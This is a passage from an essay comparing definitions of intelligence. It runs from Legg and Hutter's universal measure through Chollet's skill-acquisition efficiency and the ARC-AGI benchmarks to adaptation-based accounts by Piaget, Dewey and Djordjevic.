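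Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which gets a very low score. Deep Blue can only play chess, and chess has a tiny weight because its rules take many bits to describe. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. But a machine that had mastered only some very simple game would lose much less by its narrowness. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the ones at or below 100. An environment of 100 bits has a weight of about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

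### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a *reference machine*, a universal computer of the kind Turing described in 1936. If the language handles lists well, environments built out of lists have short programs and large weights. In another language, the same environments might need long programs and have weights near zero.

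Suppose a different machine reverses the weights in the example, so that A gets 1/8 and C gets 1/2. The specialist now scores 0.125, and the generalist scores 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.65. The two agents tied under the original weights, but the generalist now scores about five times as high, even though neither agent has changed.

A well-known theorem limits the effect of changing machines. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so the change alters *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the translator. This limit is useful when *K* measures the complexity of long strings, because a fixed number of bits matters less as the strings get longer. It helps much less here, because each bit doubles or halves a weight, and the reversal in the example needed a change of only two bits.

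Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be severe. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. If it uses the same reference machine as the test, no agent can score higher.

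Leike and Hutter show how AIXI can get a low score by describing an environment where its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then choose weights that give this environment nearly all the influence, so AIXI scores close to 0 and every agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the highest possible. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

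An examiner who had already seen a candidate's answers could rig any exam in this way, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. But nobody has found a principled way to exclude such machines. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine by how easily machines simulate one another, but the mathematics had no solution. A rule that the machine must have a short translator to some standard machine still leaves someone to choose the standard machine.

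Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, so this test of greater intelligence cannot replace weights. For any agent, there is a computable environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes a rival for doing anything else. Lippmann's committee therefore still has to decide how much weight to give sprinting relative to golf. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) argues that weights make sense only if all environments can meaningfully be placed on one scale.

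### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

No computer can calculate the score, even once the machine has been chosen. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, attribute this to the halting problem. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to try every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for identifying which ones.

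Legg and Hutter find this acceptable in a definition because they think it better to define the ideal and accept that tests only approximate it. If mathematicians instead defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. The same argument applies to Boring's definition of intelligence. He could answer that he was naming a measurement, not an ideal, but a program written specially for IQ questions would still count as intelligent by his definition.

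*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates the score without computing *K*. Legg and Veness string together random symbols from a very simple programming language and use each resulting program as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, much as the formula requires, so an agent's average reward estimates the score. They discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps without giving its response.

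An agent that acted at random scored zero. In runs of 100,000 rounds, five learning programs ranked in the order their designs would suggest, with a simplified version of AIXI first. That program learned slowly, though, and did not rank first in shorter runs. Legg and Veness varied details of the language, such as the number of symbols, and the results held. But they made only small changes to one machine, and they call their evidence a single data point.

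In an older test, the C-test of 1998, candidates supply missing letters in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Its designers, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado, count a program's running time as well as its length, which makes the complexity of each question computable. People have taken the test with plausible results, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a version that uses language models as its point of reference. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test is that it requires no action. A candidate who only completes sequences never has to explore, or to give up a sure reward to find out whether there is a better one.

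Legg and Veness also mention an experiment in which people and a simple learning program were tested in the same small artificial worlds, and the people did no better. They suspect that the worlds were too random to suit people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score very highly, since much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information. If a fuller test ranked ordinary adults below a simple program, a psychologist could reasonably object that the measure fails Carnap's requirement of similarity.

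The measure has had more influence as an ideal than as a test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum, partly because a continuum removes the need to say exactly where each level begins.

### Where the goals come from

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment supplies the reward, so each task comes with its own goal. They admit that this is artificial, since the universe does not assign rewards to particular agents, and the pain of touching a hot stove arises inside the person. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could award itself the maximum and do nothing else, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would put a separate goal system between the agent and the world, and that they made the goal system part of the environment for convenience.

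The score therefore measures how well an agent achieves goals, whatever their worth. For example, people might bring the agent hard decisions in two environments, one that rewards advice that turns out well and one that rewards advice people thank it for. In the second, a merely reassuring adviser can outscore a wise one, and the two environments count equally if their programs are equally short. The same is true of an environment that rewards curing an aunt and one that rewards poisoning her undetected. An agent that refuses to poison her loses reward, so by this measure it counts as slightly less intelligent for refusing.

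The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call the ability to achieve goals *instrumental intelligence*, because it takes goals as given. They think Nick Bostrom needs this sense of the word for his *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

They place a definition by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in the same class. For Russell, a thing's intelligence depends on how far its actions are "likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived". (He would prefer that engineers build machines that serve people's objectives rather than their own.) In this definition the goals are again the agent's own, but Russell too has no standard for judging them, so the poisoner counts as highly intelligent.

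Russell's definition differs from Legg and Hutter's in other ways. It doesn't require an agent to succeed in a wide range of environments, so a program whose only goal is to win at chess could be extremely intelligent by his definition and hardly intelligent at all by theirs. Russell also takes into account what the agent has perceived, so someone who makes a sensible choice on poor information has acted intelligently, even if a better-informed person would have chosen differently.

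### Chen's definition: prediction and benefit

Joseph Chen thinks definitions based on success include too little about how an agent succeeds. He defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", and the benefit counts only if the agent acted on the prediction.

Chen calls some predictions *spontaneous*, meaning that a person imagines without prompting what various actions would lead to, and revises the picture as news comes in. Others are *reactive*, such as knowing in an instant that a truck will hit you unless you jump. *Gainability*, his term for the ability to benefit, consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their outcomes would be. His best example concerns two people who both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves oil presses at a reasonable price and makes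 a fortune renting them out when everybody needs one. Chen considers the second person more intelligent, although both made the same prediction.

Benefit to the agent depends on the agent's own values, so effects on other people, including harm to strangers, count only if the agent cares about them. A woman who cares more about her family than herself can act intelligently by making sacrifices for them, even if she ends up worse off. The definition therefore doesn't require selfishness, but it puts no limit on what an agent may value.

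Chen concludes that the AI agents now in wide commercial use are not truly intelligent, because they lack either spontaneous prediction or gainability. Yet when he explains how an agent judges outcomes, he mentions chess programs, which assign a value to every position. Presumably nothing in the game is better or worse for the program itself, so Chen needs to say what makes a benefit the agent's own. He suggests that a machine working for its own gain would have a "minimal self", but this assumes that we already know which gains are its own. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem because they accept any reward signal.

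### Luck, resources and bodily power

People also reach their goals through good fortune, money and muscle, and a definition based on success has to avoid counting these as intelligence.

Legg and Hutter illustrate luck with a game. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note after every "Yes" and loses it after every "No", so by the thirteenth note any sensible person says "Yes". But this time, the man shoots anyone who says "Yes". A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew. Russell's definition allows for luck in the same way by including the word "likely". In Legg and Hutter's formula, averaging over environments removes most of this luck, because environments where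 a reliable pattern suddenly breaks usually take longer to describe and so get less weight. An agent can still score well by luck if the chosen reference machine happens to give more weight to environments that suit its habits.

Chen deals with luck by requiring the benefit to come from the prediction. In the marshmallow experiment, children who put off taking a treat received more later. Chen points out that an experimenter can't tell from the result alone whether a child foresaw the larger reward or made a lucky choice. Asking for the prediction beforehand can reduce the doubt, if the subject is able to answer.

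Researchers disagree more deeply about whether intelligence should depend on how efficiently a system uses computing resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter think the definition should not include efficiency. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They also accept that Block's lookup table would be highly intelligent if it performed well enough in enough environments, even if it were absurdly large.

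The rat example is convincing about how much an agent can do, but less so about how well somebody has designed a program. If a chess program wins more games after its owner buys a faster computer, the improvement comes from the computer. Russell, in *Defining Intelligence*, looks instead for the best possible program for a given machine and environment, allowing for the limited computing the machine can do before the world changes. Experience raises a similar problem, and the AI researcher François Chollet objects to scoring performance at all because developers can raise it by adding training data.

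Chen imagines a man inside a robot of superhuman strength, speed and precision. The man can now solve many problems he couldn't solve before, but he is no more intelligent. Chen uses this case against defining intelligence as solving complex problems, and it works equally well against the plain statement that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. The formula can be defended because it treats an agent only as a rule for choosing the next action from a fixed list, so a strong body is part of the environment, where every agent can use it equally.

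Chen's own definition is more vulnerable to this objection. The man in the robot foresees the truck no better than before, but he has more ways to escape it, and Chen says that an agent with more available actions is more likely to benefit. Similarly, the woman who rented out the oil presses may have had savings that her neighbour lacked. Chen proposes testing everyone in a simulated world where they have the same motor skills, and the test could also give everyone the same amount of money.

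John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, included the necessary restriction when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He left open how to separate that part from the rest. One way is to keep the body, money and information the same and change only the decision-maker. To find out how much of the poisoner's success was due to intelligence, we would ask how often other men would have escaped suspicion with the same savings, chemistry books and trusting aunt.

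## Intelligence as efficient learning

Hand considers intelligence a kind of aptitude rather than a competence, so calling someone intelligent describes how easily she learns, not how well she performs now.

Hand thinks intelligence is general in the way that being musical is. A boy with a flair for football makes fast progress at one activity, while a musical person makes fast progress on any instrument she takes up, even though playing the piano well doesn't enable her to play the flute. This is one of Hand's reasons for rejecting the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that intelligence is competence in some particular activity.

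Learning quickly isn't enough for intelligence, since nobody calls a girl intelligent merely because she learnt to swim in a week. Hand therefore adds that the aptitude is for *theorising*, which means producing, evaluating and applying theories. He counts plans, plots, rules, excuses, stories and proofs as theories. Almost every activity involves some theorising, but academic subjects and games of strategy involve far more than most sports do. He concludes that intelligence is a general aptitude for "theory-intensive activities", including practical activities that call for moral deliberation. The adviser who left school early could therefore well qualify as intelligent. The poisoner could too, because a plot is a theory in Hand's sense and he sets no condition on what theories are for.

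He admits that some people are quick at history and slow at mathematics, and says that such people have no clear place on the scale. His evidence that others do have a general aptitude is the everyday observation that some pupils learn every theoretical subject easily. This evidence is weak, though the positive correlations between mental tests also support his claim. A bigger problem is that he offers no method for comparing two learners who began with different knowledge or had different amounts of teaching.

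### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposes such a method, mainly for AI researchers. He thought they had been measuring skill instead of intelligence. A developer can raise a program's skill at almost any task by writing knowledge into it or giving it more examples, and neither necessarily makes it better at handling something new. He therefore defines a system's intelligence as its *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much new skill it gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. Under this definition, when a training procedure produces a network that plays chess, the network has the skill, but any intelligence is in the procedure.

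The calculation starts with a *scope*, the range of tasks used to measure the learner. Chollet denies that any intelligence covers all tasks. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points, for example, but they do worse than a very crude rule at finding the longest. He thinks Legg and Hutter were wrong to look for one scale for all possible agents, and proposes measuring AI on tasks that matter to people.

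*Generalisation difficulty* is how far new situations differ from those the learner practised on. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The next number, −0.1, is also labelled "true", so the rule fails. A learner who had kept both examples and used the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Chollet argues that the shortest rule for past cases may be poor preparation for new ones, which is a useful check on Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor. If the shortest rule keeps working, the generalisation difficulty is zero and success adds nothing to the learner's measured intelligence.

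*Priors* are what the learner knows about the task at the start, and irrelevant knowledge hardly counts. *Experience* is the relevant information that is new to the learner during practice. If a fast learner has absorbed everything after ten lessons, further lessons on the same material don't add to its experience, but all the lessons count for a slow learner who needs a hundred.

With a fixed pass mark for each task, the formula is

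*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

where

- *θ* is the pass mark, the level of skill at which a learner counts as having learnt the task;
- *ω* is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it;
- *C* is one possible course of practice, *p*(*C*) is its probability, and Σ means adding up over all the courses that get the learner to the pass mark;
- *GD*, *P* and *E* are generalisation difficulty, priors and experience, each as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that would pass.

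An evaluator could set *ω* to zero for poisoning, but Chollet includes *ω* to make skills at different tasks comparable and to leave out tasks people don't care about. He also doesn't model why a learner should want the skill. His definition, like Legg and Hutter's, doesn't limit final goals.

### Two learners

Suppose that learners A and B reach the same pass mark on equally difficult tasks, and that the skill contains 100 units of information. A starts with 10 units of prior knowledge and needs 90 units of experience. B starts with 90 and needs 20, because B has to encounter some of the missing information more than once to learn it.

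Chollet's formula divides by the total of prior knowledge and experience, which is 100 for A and 110 for B, so A scores 10 per cent higher. An observer who counts only experience will think B much the better learner, since B needed less than a quarter as much practice. A is like the child who joins a class knowing very little, while B is more like a classmate whose parents had already taught him most of the syllabus.

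B would score lower under Chollet's full formula than in this example. The formula measures a task's difficulty relative to what the learner already knew, so B's prior knowledge would also make the task count as easier, lowering B's score a second time. Chollet does want systems that can do a task from the start to score badly, but one penalty might have been enough.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. As a practical substitute, he offered a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers does not help. The puzzles use no words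 or symbols, and assume only knowledge that some developmental psychologists think is innate: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry.

The test is now in its third version. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains what changed each time. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and an annual contest. Machines did poorly on the first version for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved roughly 20 per cent of the puzzles with a program that tried vast numbers of possible rules. Real progress came in 2024, partly from OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason through a problem at length before answering.

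ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the earlier version. The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent. The 2026 results came out on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan. The foundation calls one of these abilities "goal-setting", but the player is discovering a goal that the designers have already set, so the test doesn't measure whether the player's own final goals are good.

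The third version also comes closer to Chollet's definition, because the score depends on how many actions players take the first time they play a game. On each level, the foundation divides a human player's number of actions by the machine's and squares the result. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Thinking between moves does not affect the score.

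Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that somebody solved each one, and a typical person would solve fewer. The action counts used for comparison also come only from people who completed the level.

Machines did terribly at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so low opening scores are partly a result of how the designers pick the tasks. But the scores rose very quickly:

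| Results published (2026) | Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September runs cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and $19,000 with the adapter. Higher reasoning settings generally made a run cheaper because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

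The gap between the two columns raises the question of what is being tested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that engineers were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, did badly at simple games. They found that its score tripled once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. A person who forgot her train of thought after every move would play badly too, so it seems fair to let a model remember.

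Other kinds of help are more questionable. The ARC Prize Foundation found that special software, written by researchers with a few of the public games in view, raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. Much of the intelligence behind the first result was presumably the researchers' own. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) likewise credits many separate design and training choices for a system's score of 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard. The system had one graphics card, nine hours and no internet access.

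### Can anyone measure priors?

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. If only experience counts, it is an outstanding learner, but so was B. The action count doesn't include anything a model learnt before the game began.

Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical. He proposes comparing only learners with similar prior knowledge, to see which reaches a fixed level of skill with the least experience. He adds that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes. A language model trained on an enormous amount of text appears to be such a system.

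The foundation has found signs of the problem in its own tests. Gemini 3 once used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt gave neither the code nor the name of the test. The foundation concluded that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training, and suspects that leading models have also been trained, intentionally or not, on huge numbers of similar ones. For ARC-AGI-3 it kept most of the games private and made them unlike the public ones. This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but the model still starts with more knowledge than an infant. The human players had prior knowledge too, since the foundation tested adults in San Francisco, most of whom have probably played a video game.

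Chollet also doesn't count every prior as a head start. He treats an inborn expectation that objects persist as knowledge, which a fair test controls for, but he counts inborn strategies for learning well as intelligence. He admits that the boundary is blurred, and it is even more blurred for language models. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. Training may have taught it facts about games or a good way to investigate anything new, and only the facts should count against it. The scores can't separate the two. They are strong evidence that the best models now learn unfamiliar games in very few moves, but much weaker evidence of how those models compare with people on Chollet's formula.

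### Wang's definition

Chollet's formula covers information but not computing time or energy, which he mentions as possible additions. By contrast, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By insufficient, he means that the system has limited processing power, that new problems can arrive at any moment and need answers in time, and that the problems can be about anything.

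A doctor in an emergency works under these conditions because she has to act before all the test results are back. A program that sorts names into alphabetical order has all the knowledge and time it needs, so it isn't intelligent by Wang's definition, however well it sorts. AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, wouldn't meet the definition either, because it needs unlimited computing power. A newly built system might meet it even if it does nothing well yet.

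Wang and Chollet agree that skill is not intelligence, but Wang's definition describes a way of working, so it gives little help in ranking two learners who both work that way. It is better at explaining why shortcuts and rough guesses can be intelligent, since a learner with unlimited time would not need them.

### The expert who has stopped learning

A surgeon who mastered her trade quickly but has learnt nothing new for ten years has not become less intelligent just because she stopped learning. Hand's definition allows for this because it treats intelligence as an aptitude, which depends on how easily someone *would* learn if she tried. Chollet's formula does too, because it averages over courses of practice that a learner might go through.

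A learning definition is harder to accept when applied to people who can no longer learn well. By this definition, Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting memories, could show intelligence in handling unfamiliar questions on the spot, but in little else. Or suppose the adviser is now very old and slow to learn, but still gives excellent advice about selling farms. She would count as intelligent only to the extent that each neighbour's problem is new to her and she works it out afresh, even though her neighbours value her mostly for the understanding she already has.

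A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. That seems about right, and Chollet could accept it. He says that he wanted a definition useful for research, not the "one true" definition, and that others may be valid in other contexts.

### Chen's objections

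Joseph Chen compared six definitions of intelligence and marked this one down. He argues that it depends on hidden assumptions of unlimited data, unlimited computing and a constant rate of learning.

The charge about data is mistaken. Chollet divides by prior knowledge and experience so that a system scores lower if it needs more of them, and he asks that tests require no more practice than a person could manage. Chen has a better case on computing, because the formula leaves it out. A machine that thinks for a year between moves would not score lower for taking so long.

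To show that learning rates vary, Chen describes one student who learns the first 90 per cent of a subject quickly and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is the faster of the two after that point, and asks which is more intelligent. Chollet's method does not need a constant rate, because it fixes a pass mark and compares how much experience each learner needs to reach it. But the first student may do better if the pass mark is 80 per cent and the second if it is 99, so the answer may depend on the pass mark, and Chollet calls that choice subjective.

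Chen objects, based on research in which children learn better, that this definition ranks children above adults. Chollet's formula seems even more vulnerable to this objection, since it counts an adult's greater knowledge against her. Hand can reply more easily, because picking up a foreign accent, which children do more readily than their parents, doesn't involve grasping a theory. On unfamiliar reasoning problems, where theorising matters, performance improves through childhood. So the objection works against a definition that counts every kind of learning, but much less well against one that specifies which kind.

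Chen's remaining worry is that machines would outrank everybody because they can quickly memorise hundreds of thousands of items. Generalisation difficulty deals with this because repeating a memorised item involves no new situation and so receives no credit.

### An aptitude for one kind of puzzle

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares five approaches to defining artificial general intelligence by what each counts as an achievement: performing tasks, replacing paid workers, reaching a level on a scale of capabilities, matching an educated adult's profile on mental tests, or acquiring skills efficiently. The paper rates how well each would support a public verdict on whether such a machine had arrived. Chollet's approach, the last of these, gets high marks for testability, breadth and specifying whom to compare with the machine. It gets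 middling marks for stability, because scores on one version of ARC-AGI don't translate into scores on the next, and for leaving unclear whether a system must set its own goals.

Aguilera Briones warns that the test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Defenders answer that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so a machine that fails them must have a real gap in its abilities. The paper calls this answer reasonable, and it is for machines that fail, but it doesn't show that a machine that passes is generally intelligent. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million adjustable values, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The language model in Frieder's system is more than 2,000 times larger. Such a small model is unlikely to have much general intelligence, so a system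 specialized for these puzzles seems able to get at least a third of them right without it.

In 2019, Chollet wrote that a good benchmark should establish statistically how well success on it predicts success at a range of real tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation argues for its tests' predictive power mostly from timing. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply when models began to reason at length, and AI agents that write software became widely useful soon afterwards. This is encouraging, but it concerns one family of systems over a couple of years, and it is much weaker than the evidence Deary and colleagues had for the predictive power of children's test scores.

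## Intelligence as adaptation and growth

*Adaptation* means adjusting to an environment, changing it or choosing another, so as to keep going or do well in it. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have goals that their designers fixed in advance, but a person who adapts over many years may end up with quite different goals from those she had at first. Several psychologists and philosophers have therefore described intelligence as a continuing relation between an agent and its surroundings, in which the agent's aims can change. They then have to explain what makes one change an improvement and another a decline.

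### Piaget's account

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget regarded intelligence as the most developed form of mental adaptation. His basic unit is the *scheme*, a pattern of action or thought, such as grasping, that a child can repeat and apply to new things. In *assimilation*, the child fits a new experience to a scheme she already has, as when a baby grasps an unfamiliar toy. In *accommodation*, she revises the scheme because the experience doesn't fit. Adaptation is a balance between the two. Piaget thought that imitation leans towards accommodation and pretend play towards assimilation, as when a child treats a shoebox as a car even though it has no wheels.

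*The Origins of Intelligence in Children* (1936) describes how Piaget's daughter Lucienne, aged sixteen months, tried to get a chain that he had put in a matchbox. She already knew how to tip the box over or hook the chain out with a finger. Piaget then left a gap of only three millimetres. Lucienne tried her finger, which was assimilation, and failed. She stopped, looked hard at the gap, and opened and closed her mouth several times, wider each time. Then she put her finger in the gap and pulled the box open. Piaget thought the mouth movements were her way of thinking about a wider opening before she had words for it. This is a father's interpretation of one child, but she had clearly changed her method.

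Her goal stayed the same throughout. Piaget also saw infants acquire goals by accident. At three months, Lucienne kicked in her cot, noticed that the dolls hanging above it swung, and started kicking again at once.

Piaget counted a later way of thinking as progress if it could cope with disturbances that upset the earlier one. This standard helps us judge methods, but not goals. If the poisoner reads about a suspicious doctor and changes his plan, he accommodates just as Lucienne did.

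### Dewey and the revision of ends

The American philosopher John Dewey paid more attention to goals. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), he treats acting with an aim and acting intelligently as the same thing, and holds that people are unintelligent to the extent that they don't foresee the probable results of their actions. He defines education as the reconstruction of experience, reorganising it so that it makes more sense and leaves the person better able to direct what happens next. People use intelligence to do this when they meet a difficulty, imagine what various actions would bring about, try one and learn from the result.

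Dewey thought that an aim starts as a rough sketch, and that trying to carry it out also tests whether it was worth having. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he borrowed a story from the essayist Charles Lamb, in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and from then on burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey argued that this is absurd only because what people must give up to reach an end affects the end's value. A person who thinks about what it takes to get something may therefore reasonably stop wanting it.

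Someone who believes in fixed final goals could say that the villagers wanted both houses and pork but were bad at trading one against the other, so their mistake was about means. But final goals sometimes change through experience. A girl who takes up the violin to please her parents may come to love music for its own sake. Another person may try a slot machine to pass the time and come to care about little else. Both have acquired a new final goal by trying something, so Dewey needs a way to tell the two cases apart.

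His answer was growth. In the chapter *Education as Growth*, he writes that there is nothing to which growth is relative "save more growth". He refused to name a further end because teachers would have to push children towards an end outside the process, and the children would learn to conform and to dread the unfamiliar. He also disliked seeing a child as an unfinished adult, and in the same chapter he describes immaturity as a positive ability, "the power to grow". By this standard the violin is probably better than the slot machine, because it leads to more music and new friends while the gambling crowds other things out.

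### Why survival is too easy a test

Few people would take bacteria or cockroaches as models of intelligence, even though both are extremely good at staying alive, the simpler measure of success that biology seems to offer. Joseph Chen lists bacteria along with viruses that infect several species, tardigrades (tiny animals that withstand freezing and high pressure), and jumping spiders, which vary their hunting movements to suit the prey. The spiders are a weaker example of survival without intelligence, because that sort of flexibility leads some people to credit an animal with intelligence.

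Chen also thinks intelligence produces adaptation, which makes adaptation evidence of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. He adds that the definition undervalues planning for a different environment, because it defines success as fitting the current one. Adaptation remains popular with experts, though. Chen cites a 2018 survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis in which 56 per cent of respondents endorsed Pei Wang's version, more than endorsed any of the other eight definitions.

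Part of the trouble comes from confusing individuals with species. A population of bacteria becomes resistant to a drug largely because the vulnerable ones die, and no single bacterium has to learn anything. Likewise, a tardigrade doesn't work out how to survive the cold. Piaget and Dewey both described changes an individual makes to its own way of acting, which excludes most of Chen's examples. Their accounts also leave room for planning, since Dewey's thinker imagines consequences before acting, but they don't provide a way to measure intelligence.

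### Adaptive reach

A paper from October 2026 tries to provide one. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, begins from the fact that crystals, flames and hurricanes all build or maintain order without being intelligent. Boris Djordjevic, the founder of a company that makes AI tools, thinks that they lack internal structure that helps them predict and control what matters to them. His measure of capability is *adaptive reach*:

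*A*(*π*; *μ*) = average of *S<sub>e</sub>*(*π*) over environments *e* drawn from *μ*

where

- *π* is the system, such as an animal, a program or a team;
- *μ* is a chosen collection of environments, with a probability for each;
- *S<sub>e</sub>*(*π*) is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the system stays viable or achieves the relevant goal in environment *e*.

Suppose there are two equally likely environments, a frozen lake and a court of law, and an agent's reach is its average success across them. If success means being alive after a month, a tardigrade's reach is close to 1 and that of a lawyer without a coat is about 0.5. If success means winning a case, the tardigrade's reach is 0 and the lawyer's is half her usual success rate in court. The ranking reverses even though only the criterion for success has changed.

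Djordjevic accepts this, saying that the criterion is a parameter of the framework and that physics alone does not supply it. For an organism it might be survival, and for a machine it might be a goal or safety limit that somebody has set. He adds that other definitions also depend on such choices and that he has merely made the dependence explicit. This is fair, since Legg and Hutter's formula also depends on a choice of rewards and weights.

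A system could still have high reach merely by being tough, so Djordjevic adds a second quantity, *useful structure*. This is the amount of information that a system's internal state carries about the parts of the future that matter for success, beyond what its raw observations provide. A third quantity measures the gain in useful structure per unit of energy spent acquiring it. Because these quantities are separate, the surgeon who has learned nothing new for ten years scores zero on the third but keeps her useful structure and her reach.

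He illustrates the idea with three simple programs. In each of eight training rounds, a program receives two binary digits, one that determines which action will keep it safe and one that is irrelevant. He then estimates each program's reach over 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information.

| Program | What it stores | Useful information | Correct in training | Adaptive reach |
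|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | The digit that matters | 1 bit | 100% | 1.00 |
| Lookup table | Both digits | 1 bit | 100% | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | The irrelevant digit | 0 bits | 50% | 0.00 |

The lookup table does as well as the rule learner in training but fails in nearly half of the new environments. Erasing a bit of memory takes a minimum amount of energy, and Djordjevic counts 24 erasures for the table and 16 for the rule learner, so the table needs more energy. The rule learner therefore gains 50 per cent more useful information for the same energy.

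This measure neatly distinguishes learning from hoarding, but it depends on Djordjevic's choice of which digit mattered. If he had made safety depend on the other digit, the noise memoriser would have held the useful information and the rule learner none. Similarly, a burglar's knowledge of alarm systems is useful structure if the goal is to get into houses, and the measure can't be used to judge whether he should have a different goal.

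### Values from evolution

Living things may not need anyone to choose the criterion for them. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that evolved intelligence has values built into it. Unlike a river that is drying up, a thirsty animal acts to replace the water it has lost. An organism has to keep taking in food and rebuilding its parts or it will die, so some conditions are good for it and others bad.

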